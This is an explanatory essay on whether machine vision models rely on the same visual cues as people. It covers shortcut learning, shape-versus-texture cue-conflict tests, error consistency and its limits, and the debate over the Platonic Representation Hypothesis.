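# Will machine vision come to rely on the same cues as human vision, and what follows for trusting its judgments?

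## What does it mean for a machine and a person to use different visual cues?

Machine vision is the branch of computing that turns images into judgments, such as which animal a photograph shows, whether a scan contains a tumour, or where a road ends. Since about 2012 most of it has used neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. On many recognition tasks the best networks now score as well as people, but they can reach the same answers using different cues. For example, a person and a network can both label a picture "cat" when the person goes by the outline of the head and back and the network by the look of the fur.

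A *cue* is a property of an image that a viewer, human or machine, uses to judge what the image shows. Colour can be a cue, and so can background, since grass makes a cow more likely. Most of the argument in this field has been about shape and texture. Texture is the fine, repeating surface pattern of an object, while shape is the overall arrangement of its outline and parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give a test for texture: it stays recognisable when someone cuts the picture into small patches, as honeycomb does. Shape does not repeat, and it includes more than the silhouette. An iPod and a comic book are both rectangles, but people can tell them apart by the parts inside.

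The line between shape and texture is blurry. A single bottle has a shape, but a photograph packed with bottles works as a texture. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, says in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that one can think of texture as shape at a fine scale.

### How training leaves the cue open

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. For a colour image, three numbers at each pixel give the strengths of three colours, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in these experiments, has 150,528 numbers. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces an answer, such as a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The pattern of activity in the intermediate layers is the network's *representation* of the image. The word also refers to the corresponding pattern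 of activity in a brain.

Adjustable values called weights, which start out random, determine how strongly each number in one layer affects the next layer. In the classic form of training, the network processes a large collection of photographs that people have already labelled. An algorithm compares the network's output for each photograph with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right label more probable. After many repetitions, the network labels most of the photographs correctly. ImageNet, the labelled collection behind much of the research on this subject, has the 1,000 categories just mentioned. Many newer networks learn instead to match pictures with their captions, or to fill in hidden parts of a picture. All these kinds of training keep whatever reduces the error.

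The training procedure doesn't specify that a network should use ears or fur. If several regularities in the training images lead to the right answer, the network can learn any of them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network had learned to use position, where people would normally use shape. Its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons around.

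More pictures of the original kind would never have revealed this, because all three rules give the right answer on them. The network's design matters too. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have relied on position in this task. So the cue a network learns depends on the images, the training target and the architecture, and a high score alone does not show which cue it learned. Position here was a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training images but fails where the system is used. Grass is also a shortcut for a network whose training images show cows only in meadows.

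### The cat with elephant skin

An experiment from 2018 and 2019 made cues a central topic. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape, as many researchers then assumed. Ordinary photographs are no use for testing this, because a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, each of which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another.

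A well-known test image combines a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin. An algorithm called style transfer altered the pixels until the picture's layout matched the cat and its texture matched the skin. A person plainly sees a cat with a strange grey hide. ResNet-50, one of the networks tested, gave "tabby cat" 71 percent for the original photograph and "Indian elephant" 81 percent for the skin alone. Its top three answers for the combined image were "Indian elephant" at 64 percent, then the indri, a kind of lemur, and the black swan.

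The full set held 1,280 images, made from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, car and clock. Ten people looked at each image for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), then at visual noise meant to cut short any slower processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants received neutral instructions to click on the category they saw, and were told there was no right or wrong answer.

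When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The figures for the four networks were 42.9 percent (AlexNet), 31.2 percent (GoogLeNet), 22.1 percent (ResNet-50) and 17.2 percent (VGG-16). Another ten people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still gave a substantial number of shape answers, which suggests that people find shape hard to ignore.

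These percentages leave out every trial on which the viewer named neither object. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks. Kim and colleagues later confirmed this, and added that shape and texture are often unequally visible, so a viewer may choose one simply because it is clearer.

The interpretation is also disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs instead of setting two cues against each other. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28 percent when they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, the form of small parts. They argue that such networks rely more on local shape than on texture. People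 kept 76 percent of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures, so people and the network differ under either interpretation.

The experiment is best treated as a historical starting point, because its four networks date from 2012 to 2015 and their figures are not fixed properties of machine vision. ResNet-50's figure rose from 22 to 81 percent after retraining on pictures stripped of their usual texture. Retraining may not even be necessary, since *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that a larger network of the same family reaches about 80 percent if the images are blurred before it processes them.

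### Same answers, same mistakes, same representation

People who say that a machine sees as we do may mean that it gives the same answers, that it makes the same mistakes, or that it organises images in the same way internally. The example of the stars and moons shows that a machine can resemble us in one of these ways without resembling us in all of them.

Suppose a person sorts the pictures by shape and a network sorts them by position. They agree every time on pictures like the training ones. But if a star appears in the top left corner, the network labels it a moon and the person does not, so their mistakes differ. Their internal organisation presumably differed even when their answers matched. The person groups a star with other stars wherever it sits, whereas a network that uses only position must group it with whatever else appears in that corner.

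Two viewers can score equally well on real photographs yet make different mistakes, which is easy to overlook. If each is right on 96 percent of the photographs and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 92 of every 100 by chance alone. This high agreement is not evidence that they use the same method. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency (κ), which is how far two viewers get the same images right and wrong beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A κ of zero means no more overlap than chance, and a κ of one means complete overlap.

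On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96 percent of the time. On the cue-conflict images, however, κ between ResNet-50 and people was only 0.068, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Between one person and another it was 0.331, which is a more sensible standard for a machine than 1. ResNet-50 and the brain-inspired CORnet-S reached 0.711 with each other, so they behaved largely alike despite their quite different designs.

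Systems that answer questions about images in words show something similar. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026), a paper on designing charts for machine readers, reviews a test by Bendeck and Stasko in which GPT-4, now an old model, scored at the 16th percentile of human participants on reading charts. GPT-4's errors also differed in kind from those people make, which is more telling than the low score. Verma and colleagues found distinguishable error patterns in all eight models they tested.

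Even if a machine and a person made identical mistakes, that would not prove they used the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with quicksort and mergesort, two computer procedures that put a list in the same order by different steps. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show the same thing in neural networks. They compared two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull by computing the colour of every pixel from its coordinates. One came from an open-ended process in which networks evolved over many generations, and the other learned the finished picture by conventional training. Displaying each network's internal units as pictures shows that the two build up the skull in dramatically different ways. The evolved network keeps different aspects of the image largely separate, while the trained one scatters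 and mixes them. These networks draw a single image and recognise nothing, so the example shows only that such a difference is possible.

The inference is safer in the other direction. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two systems behave differently, something inside them must differ, either the representation or the step that turns it into an answer. A network that answers "elephant" for the elephant-skinned cat may still carry information about the cat's shape in its middle layers, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) stresses, without relying on it in the final step.

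Researchers can directly compare the internal representations of two systems by checking which images each system treats as similar or different. The degree to which the systems agree is their *representational alignment*. Researchers can estimate people's representations from their judgments of similarity. *AI's vision problem*, by Robbins, gives the example of a coffee mug, which is more like a glass of water than like a computer, partly because of what people do with it. Training a network only to produce the label "mug" doesn't push it to represent the mug as similar to the glass.

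### A difference in cues is not a lack of skill

All four of the 2019 networks could recognise the source pictures, including the cat and the elephant skin, because Geirhos and colleagues replaced any object or texture that one of the networks failed to recognise. The networks differed from people in which cue decided their answer when shape and texture conflicted.

The results for silhouettes are harder to interpret. People recognised 75 percent of them, and the networks recognised 54 percent on average. This gap in skill might mean that the networks are worse at using shape, but it might equally have arisen because they had trained on photographs and had no practice with black cut-outs.

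A model can also become more accurate without revealing much about which cues it uses. *LAION-C* (2025), a test using heavily distorted images, finds that the best vision models now match or slightly exceed people, even on distortions the models probably never saw in training. A few years earlier, people were far ahead. The models could have improved by adopting human cues or by making better use of other cues. A viewer that uses human cues can still make mistakes. Robbins considers a photograph of a hairless cat. A system that emphasised shape might still mistake the cat for another mammal of similar build, but it would be unlikely to answer "elephant". A simple count of errors would treat these two wrong answers alike.

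### What could happen as models improve

As machine vision improves, it may come to rely on the same cues as people, perhaps because those cues hold up best across the variety of scenes in the world. Or the cues may remain different, because images contain patterns that predict the answer well but that people largely ignore. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Comparative Vision Science*, a summary of one group's experiments, describes machine decisions as remarkably consistent across architectures and training methods, yet distinct from human ones. This is what one would expect if machines were converging on a common way of seeing that differs from ours.

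The remaining possibility is that machine and human vision converge only in some respects and for some tasks. Geirhos and colleagues found early signs of this in 2020, when they compared sixteen networks of differing accuracy. The more accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but accuracy made no difference on cue-conflict images or line drawings. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks' errors were slightly less human-like, though that comparison included only two human participants.

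The cues a model uses may depend as much on its field of use as on its quality. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on everyday photographs depend mostly on shape, those trained on medical images give more weight to colour, and those trained on satellite images rely more on texture. Among the models for everyday photographs, the ones trained on images together with text came closest to people. If these differences between fields hold, human-like cues in a model for everyday photographs are weak evidence that a model for medical scans uses such cues too.

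## How can one tell which cues a viewer relies on?

Researchers have to infer which cues a viewer relies on from the viewer's answers or internal activity. The debate over machine cues draws mainly on five ways of doing this.

Much of the behavioural evidence comes from the model-vs-human benchmark, which Robert Geirhos and co-workers released in 2021. It consists of 17 experiments on ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories. Twelve distort the pictures to varying degrees, for example by adding noise. The other five use sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, restyled pictures and cue-conflict images. The procedure follows the original cue-conflict experiment, and people see each picture for 200 milliseconds. A network receives the same pictures and the same 16 options. The benchmark measures the network's accuracy, shape bias and error consistency with people.

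The benchmark compares networks with human vision at a glance, because people see each image only briefly. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* points out that with more time people would move their eyes and make fewer mistakes.

### Shape bias

*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among the cue-conflict trials that a viewer answered by either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

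Suppose a network classifies 1,200 cue-conflict images and gives 300 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 700 that match neither. Its shape bias is 300/500, or 0.60, which excludes the 58 percent of trials where the answer matched neither cue. A network with 720 shape answers and 480 texture answers would also score 0.60, though it would be far better at recognising both shape and texture.

The score can rise because a network has become worse at using texture, so a high score does not show that the network is good at using shape. Blurring the images raises the score in this way, since it removes fine texture and leaves the coarse outline.

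*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that a network cannot pass just by ignoring texture. An image generator makes pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, arranged to form, for instance, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Across 86 networks, the correlation between this score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41 percent of the variation in the other. Retraining on restyled pictures greatly raised shape bias but raised the anagram score little or not at all.

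A viewer's measured shape bias also depends on the list of permitted answers. Suppose a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit", followed by "cat". If "rabbit" is not on the list, the experimenter records "cat", and the network gets credit for a cue it may not have recognised. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape on 4 percent of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21 percent when they could give any label. With the restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. These averages imply a shape bias of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the restricted list, for the same networks. The restricted list is defensible, because the people in the experiments also had only 16 options.

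Kim and colleagues propose scoring shape and texture separately. Their test has 6,000 source images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. The network ranks all its labels, and its score depends on how high it places the right one. A network that is poor at both cues then gets two low scores, whereas a single ratio could hide that weakness.

### Error consistency

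Error consistency doesn't need conflicting cues, only images on which both viewers sometimes fail. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is what they would reach if their errors were independent: the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates. Then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

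If a person and a network are each right on 80 percent of the images, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 78 percent, κ is 0.10/0.32, or about 0.31.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, for two equally accurate viewers, as the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if the rest were independent. In the example, the network agrees with the person as much as if it had copied 31 percent of the person's hits and misses.

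A high κ does not show that two viewers rely on the same cue, because some images, such as very dark ones, are hard for any viewer whichever cue it uses. κ also doesn't measure which wrong answer each viewer gave, so if a person takes a blurred cat for a dog and a network takes it for a truck, they count as agreeing. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore also report misclassification agreement, which is how often two viewers choose the same category when both are wrong.

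A more serious difficulty arises when one viewer is more accurate than the other. Suppose the network is right on 95 images out of 100 and the person on 80. Their errors overlap as much as possible if all five of the network's errors are also errors of the person. The two still disagree on the person's other 15 errors, so their observed agreement cannot exceed 0.85. Their expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. This puts a ceiling on κ of 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35, and the ceiling drops quickly as the network improves:

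| Network's accuracy (person: 80%) | Expected agreement | Highest possible observed agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The same thing happens on the model-vs-human benchmark. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* calculates that no network could exceed an average κ of 0.674 with the people tested there, and that a network would need an accuracy of 67 percent to reach this figure. As accuracy approaches 100 percent, the highest possible κ approaches zero.

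So when a network outperforms people, its κ can be low because it makes fewer mistakes. Klein and colleagues warn against reading such a result as evidence of a different process. *Low-Pass Filtering*, which shares some authors with their paper, nevertheless claims that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that humans do not. This doesn't seem to follow. A network that used exactly the human cues, but with less noise than a person who had a fifth of a second to look, would also outscore people and have a lower κ. A low κ from a superhuman model could therefore reflect either different cues or the same cues used with less noise, and one should at least compare it with the highest κ that the model's accuracy allows.

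Klein and colleagues recommend using images hard enough that people get about half of them right. The copying interpretation of κ then holds whatever the network's accuracy, which makes κ easier to interpret, but κ still has a ceiling. If a person is right on 50 percent of images and a network is right on 95 percent, they can agree on at most 55 percent. Chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, so κ cannot exceed 0.10.

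When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency (κ) in 2020, they described it as disentangled from accuracy, although the same paper derives limits on κ that depend on the accuracies of the two viewers being compared. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), Athreya and Malladi compare 45 models with people and also hold that accuracy leaves κ free to vary. They show that κ is a rescaled covariance, which measures how far a model tends to be right on the images that more people get right, and they argue that accuracy fixes only the model's average. But when every answer is either right or wrong, the average also limits the covariance, because a model that is right on nearly every image has almost no variation that could covary with people's results. On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, so accuracy alone may explain part of the shortfall in κ that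 most of these models showed.

Measuring small differences in κ also takes many trials. Even with 400 images, the 95 percent confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the gap between humans and machines on the benchmark. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 52 networks tested there and confirmed that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per viewer, at an accuracy of around 75 percent and never above 90.

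### Maps of what mattered in the image

A viewer's answers do not show which part of a picture led to them. An *attribution map* estimates which regions of the picture most influenced a network's decision. One method is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the network's score for "cat" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Another is to cover one patch at a time and record how far the score falls.

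To compare such maps with human vision, researchers need to know which regions matter to people. Drew Linsley and colleagues collected this information with an online game called ClickMe. A player sees a photograph and paints over the parts that seem most useful for recognising the object, while a network tries to name the object from those parts alone. Researchers combine many players' marks into a map of the regions that people consider important. They then correlate this map with the network's attribution map and judge the result against the agreement between different groups of players.

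Even a perfect match between a person's map and a network's would show only that both rely on the same parts of the image. A cat's head contains both the outline of the ears and the fur, and in the image of the cat with elephant skin, the conflicting cues of shape and texture occupy the same pixels. A person who relies on the outline and a network that relies on the skin texture could therefore produce nearly the same map.

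Both maps may also be inaccurate. Players mark what they believe is useful, which may differ from what their vision uses, and the game rewards them for helping a network. For the network's map, Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that some methods of visualising networks had proved misleading.

### Choosing the odd one out

Another method is to test which objects a viewer treats as alike. In an odd-one-out trial, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one that fits least well with the other two. THINGS, the largest collection of such judgments, has 4.7 million, based on photographs of 1,854 objects. These trials have no correct answer, so a machine cannot become too accurate for the comparison, as it can with κ.

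A network doesn't have to make a choice itself. Researchers take its representation of each picture and calculate how similar each pair is. The odd one out is the picture left over from the most similar pair. To get probabilities instead of a single choice, they use a formula in which S is the similarity of a pair and T sets how random the choices are:

probability that a is the odd one out = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

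Suppose the similarity is 2 between a mug and a glass, 1 between the mug and a computer, and 0 between the glass and the computer, and that T is 1. The formula then gives the computer a 67 percent chance of being the odd one out, the glass 24 percent and the mug 9 percent.

Two people who judge the same three pictures agree about two-thirds of the time, so a model that predicts individual choices correctly 67 percent of the time is doing about as well as possible. Athreya and Malladi instead scored models against the most common human choice, and in their 500 trials a model that always picked the same position could score 39 percent without using the pictures. Several small models did little more than that.

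A network that makes human-like choices has a human-like sense of which objects belong together, at least for the pictures tested. But its choices don't reveal which cues it used. Mugs and glasses share a shape, a use and perhaps a kitchen table in the background, and any of these could make the network's representations of them similar.

### Predicting brain responses

The remaining measure compares activity inside a network with activity in a brain. Researchers show the same images to both. They record from neurons through electrodes, usually in monkeys, or measure human brain activity in a scanner. For each neuron or small region of the brain, they look for weights that turn the activity of the network's units into a prediction:

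predicted response = w₁ × (activity of unit 1) + w₂ × (activity of unit 2) + … + constant

When a network has more units than the experiment has images, some weighting of its units will fit almost any recording. Researchers therefore test the weighting on images they left out of the fit. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, often adjusted for noise in the recordings. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, includes tests of this kind.

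A good prediction shows that researchers can estimate the brain's response by simply weighting the network's activity. But the researchers fit those weights themselves, so a unit that hardly affects the network's own decisions can receive a large weight if it tracks the brain well. The score is also weak evidence about cues when outline and surface vary together across the images, because a network that encodes one can then predict a brain that uses the other.

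### Is the best-fitting model the right one?

When researchers adjust every network to fit human data as closely as possible, the network that fits best may not be the one that most resembled people before the adjustment. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how often such comparisons pick the wrong network. They used odd-one-out choices, which are easier to simulate realistically than brain recordings, but the adjustment was similar to the kind used with those recordings. Before calculating similarities, they multiplied each network's representations by a matrix of weights fitted to the choices. For a network with 1,000 units in its last representational layer, this matrix has a million adjustable weights.

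Avitan and Golan first fitted 20 networks of varied design to 4.5 million human judgments. Several came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and none was significantly better than all the others. Human data could not settle which network was right, because nobody knows the true answer for people. So they generated artificial choices from one of the fitted networks, which meant they knew the right answer, and set T so that the choices varied as much as people's do. They then fitted all 20 networks, including the source, to these choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted new choices about new images. They repeated this with each network as the source and with 30 random samples of trials, which gave 600 tests for every dataset size.

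If the method were reliable, the source network would nearly always win these contests. Blind guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time. With a few thousand training trials, the source won less than 20 percent of the time, and with 100,000, which is typical for a small-scale experiment of this kind, it won less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million trials, it won less than 80 percent of the time, so the method provides some information but isn't reliable.

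The mistakes were systematic. One network, a version of CLIP (a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions), repeatedly fit the data best when another network had produced them. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. When Avitan and Golan compared 30 networks, the method's accuracy levelled off near 70 percent. Even when it only had to identify the kind of training (on labels, on pictures alone, or on pictures with text), it was right in only 73.7 percent of tests.

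This is largely because fitting changes the networks being tested. The weights pulled all the networks' representations towards the human pattern, and those that had started furthest away moved the most. For these heavily altered networks, a rival often predicted the data better than the network that had generated them. Using fewer adjustable weights kept the networks more distinct and made the source easier to identify, but worsened their predictions of human choices.

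Avitan and Golan acknowledge that their study does not show how large the problem is for brain recordings, which are continuous measurements of many responses at once. Their test was easier than real research in one respect, because the source of the responses was always one of the 20 candidate networks, which is never true of the human visual system. They recommend testing models on images chosen to make the candidates disagree, which could help more than adding more of the usual trials.

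### Why the measures can disagree

CORnet-S, the brain-inspired network from the first section, led the Brain-Score ranking when its designers introduced it, but Geirhos and colleagues found that its errors on cue-conflict images matched people's errors no better than ResNet-50's did. These results are compatible because brain prediction depends on the information in a network's activity, while κ depends on how the network uses that information in its final decision.

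Differences in accuracy can also make shape bias and κ diverge. A network that always follows shape on cue-conflict images but makes hardly any mistakes on the rest of the benchmark would have a very high shape bias and a low κ.

Even with the same method, the choice of task affects which models seem most human-like. Athreya and Malladi ranked their models by human-likeness on four tasks, including judging colours and recognising silhouettes, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from only 0.15 to 0.62. The difficulty of the images can also change the ranking. Xu and colleagues grouped the benchmark's distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, and found that the strength of the distortion determined whether convolutional networks or vision transformers (a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another) made the more human-like errors. Under the most extreme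 distortions, people were guessing and hardly agreed with one another, so there was no human pattern for a network to match.

Of the five measures, only shape bias requires images in which cues conflict. With ordinary photographs of cats, a close match in attribution maps, odd-one-out choices or brain activity could arise whether the viewer relies on the fur or the outline. To find out which one matters, an experimenter has to alter the fur, keep the outline the same, and see whether the result changes.

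## Why might better machines come to see as people do?

Several people have argued that if researchers repeated that experiment on each new generation of networks, altering the fur but not the outline, the results should move gradually towards those of human viewers. They disagree about whether the cause would be the structure of the world, the difficulty of the tasks, or the fact that people took the photographs and wrote the captions.

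### One world and many tasks

The best-known argument comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that neural networks are converging on a single representation, whatever their data and purpose, and that this representation is a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall; photographs and captions correspond to those shadows.

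The argument begins with the premise that one world produces all the images, and all the text as well. Huh and colleagues turn this into a small piece of mathematics. Imagine a world made of separate events, which one learner knows through pictures and another through sentences. Each learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell the pairs that occurred close together in time from random ones. A learner that does this as well as possible assigns to two observations a and b, apart from a constant,

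similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

where P(a) is how often a occurs overall and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If saucers turn up in 1 percent of all scenes but in 20 percent of scenes with a cup, the ratio is 20 and the similarity is about 3. Neither pictures nor words appear in the formula, so both learners should arrive at the same similarities.

That last step holds only if each observation preserves the whole event. Huh and colleagues concede that real observations don't. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. They suggest that two systems can then agree only up to a limit set by the information they share. This objection is weaker when a person and a machine look at the same photograph, but it still applies, because a person with a fifth of a second to look takes in less than a network that receives every pixel.

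The next premise is that the more tasks a system must serve, the fewer representations will serve them all. A representation good enough for ten tasks is also good enough for the first five, so extra tasks can only remove candidates. The stars and moons from the first section show how this might favour human cues. The position rule fails once we add pictures with the stars and moons in random places, and counting white pixels fails once we add some large moons and small stars, which leaves shape.

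But those additions worked because they included pictures in which the alternatives to shape gave wrong answers. With a million more pictures of small moons, counting would still have worked. More tasks therefore favour one cue over another only if the two cues sometimes give different answers. Nearly every photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so adding more of them would do little to favour either cue.

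Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to converge more. If there is a best representation, a small model may be unable to express it, while a large one can. But a large model can also express many needlessly complicated fits to the same data, so the argument also depends on networks being biased toward simple solutions, and larger networks more strongly so. What counts as simple depends on the network. The network in the stars-and-moons example learned to use position, which is harder for a convolutional network to exploit. Conventional training also gave Kumar and colleagues' skull-drawing network a tangled representation, although a tidier one existed. And a bias toward simplicity could make large networks converge on the same shortcut.

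### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured convergence by checking whether two models give each picture the same neighbours, meaning the pictures they represent as most similar to it. For example, if the two nearest neighbours of a cat picture are the tiger and the dog in one model, and the dog and the sofa in the other, the models share one neighbour out of two, which gives a score of 0.5. The neighbour overlap is the average score over all the pictures, and it reaches 1 only if the models share every neighbour.

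The same method can compare a vision model with a language model trained only on text. The vision model finds neighbours among the pictures, and the language model finds neighbours among their captions. The main comparison used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and ten neighbours for each. Choosing neighbours at random would give an average overlap of 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

Among 78 vision models, those that handled more of the tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations, while the weaker models differed from one another as well as from the strong ones. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models in which items it represented as similar. This overlap never exceeded 0.16, which is far above chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remainder is noise or a real difference.

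### The tests of 2026

One weakness is the small size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 percent. In a collection this small, any reasonable model will put a car near other vehicles, because nothing more similar is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures with captions, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. When they counted the nearest 1 percent instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed about the same.

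Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the detail differently. Missing information does not fully explain this, since longer captions stopped improving the match somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Their figures suggest, however, that the mismatch extends beyond fine detail. They compared how models rank all the similarities in a set of ImageNet photographs. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, vision and language models agreed 77 to 85 percent as much as two vision models did. Over the whole set, they agreed only 51 to 58 percent as much.

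For a comparison with human vision, the agreement between two vision models matters more than the agreement between pictures and words. Pairs of models working in the same medium kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 16,384 images in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Their fitted slopes imply that each doubling of the collection cut the overlap by about a third for vision–language pairs and by about 14 percent for pairs of vision models, but hardly changed it for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. So vision models with different training agree less about close likenesses than about rough ones, even when given identical pictures.

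Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend held for recent language models. When they ranked the models by their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with vision had levelled off, and the line fitted to older models predicted the newer models' agreement worse than a simple average would have. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by two tests closer to plain text prediction.

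Another criticism is that some similarity scores rise with the size of the models even when their representations are unrelated, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A model that describes each picture with more numbers has more chances to resemble another model by accident. So does a model with more layers, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

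To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs, so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the score many times. The threshold is the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled versions exceed. Then

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

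After calibration, the trend largely vanished for global measures, which use the similarities between all the pictures at once. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), the most widely used of these, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which implies the Aristotelian one.

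Shi and colleagues reply that the lost trend may come from the way the calibration handles layers. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and it is higher for layers whose activity varies in more independent directions. If one takes the best match over all layers, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance level. When that level grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can remove a trend or even reverse it. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level in every layer and escapes the problem. They tested four families of language models, measuring the trend as the correlation between CKA and model size:

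| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the layers in advance, either the middle or the last, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four model families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, especially since two of the families had only three model sizes each.

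Another result in the same paper is more worrying for the hypothesis, because it affects neighbour overlap as well. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme activity values before comparing models, and a conclusion about how machines represent reality should not depend on that choice. But when Shi and colleagues skipped the trimming, the trends for the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

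*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify more exactly what the models share by linking all the items in a collection with the shortest possible network of connections. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items were directly linked, though much less on the lengths of the links. The paper interprets this as agreement about global structure. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the result largely repeats the evidence about neighbours.

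In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that each object has a short list of attributes, and that capable models learn the same lists but give the attributes different weights. Objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every model, though the exact distances would vary. If they are right, two viewers could both register a cat's outline and skin, and agree about its neighbours among ordinary photographs, but still disagree about the cat with elephant skin, because the answer there depends on how much weight each viewer gives to outline and to skin.

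The Platonic hypothesis would be in doubt if vision models kept improving at many tasks without agreeing more about which items in a large collection are most alike. The 2026 tests mostly varied the language model rather than the vision model, so they do not settle this.

### From one another to people

All this evidence compares machines with machines, so the machines could be converging on a way of seeing that people don't share. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, for example, made errors much more like each other's than like people's.

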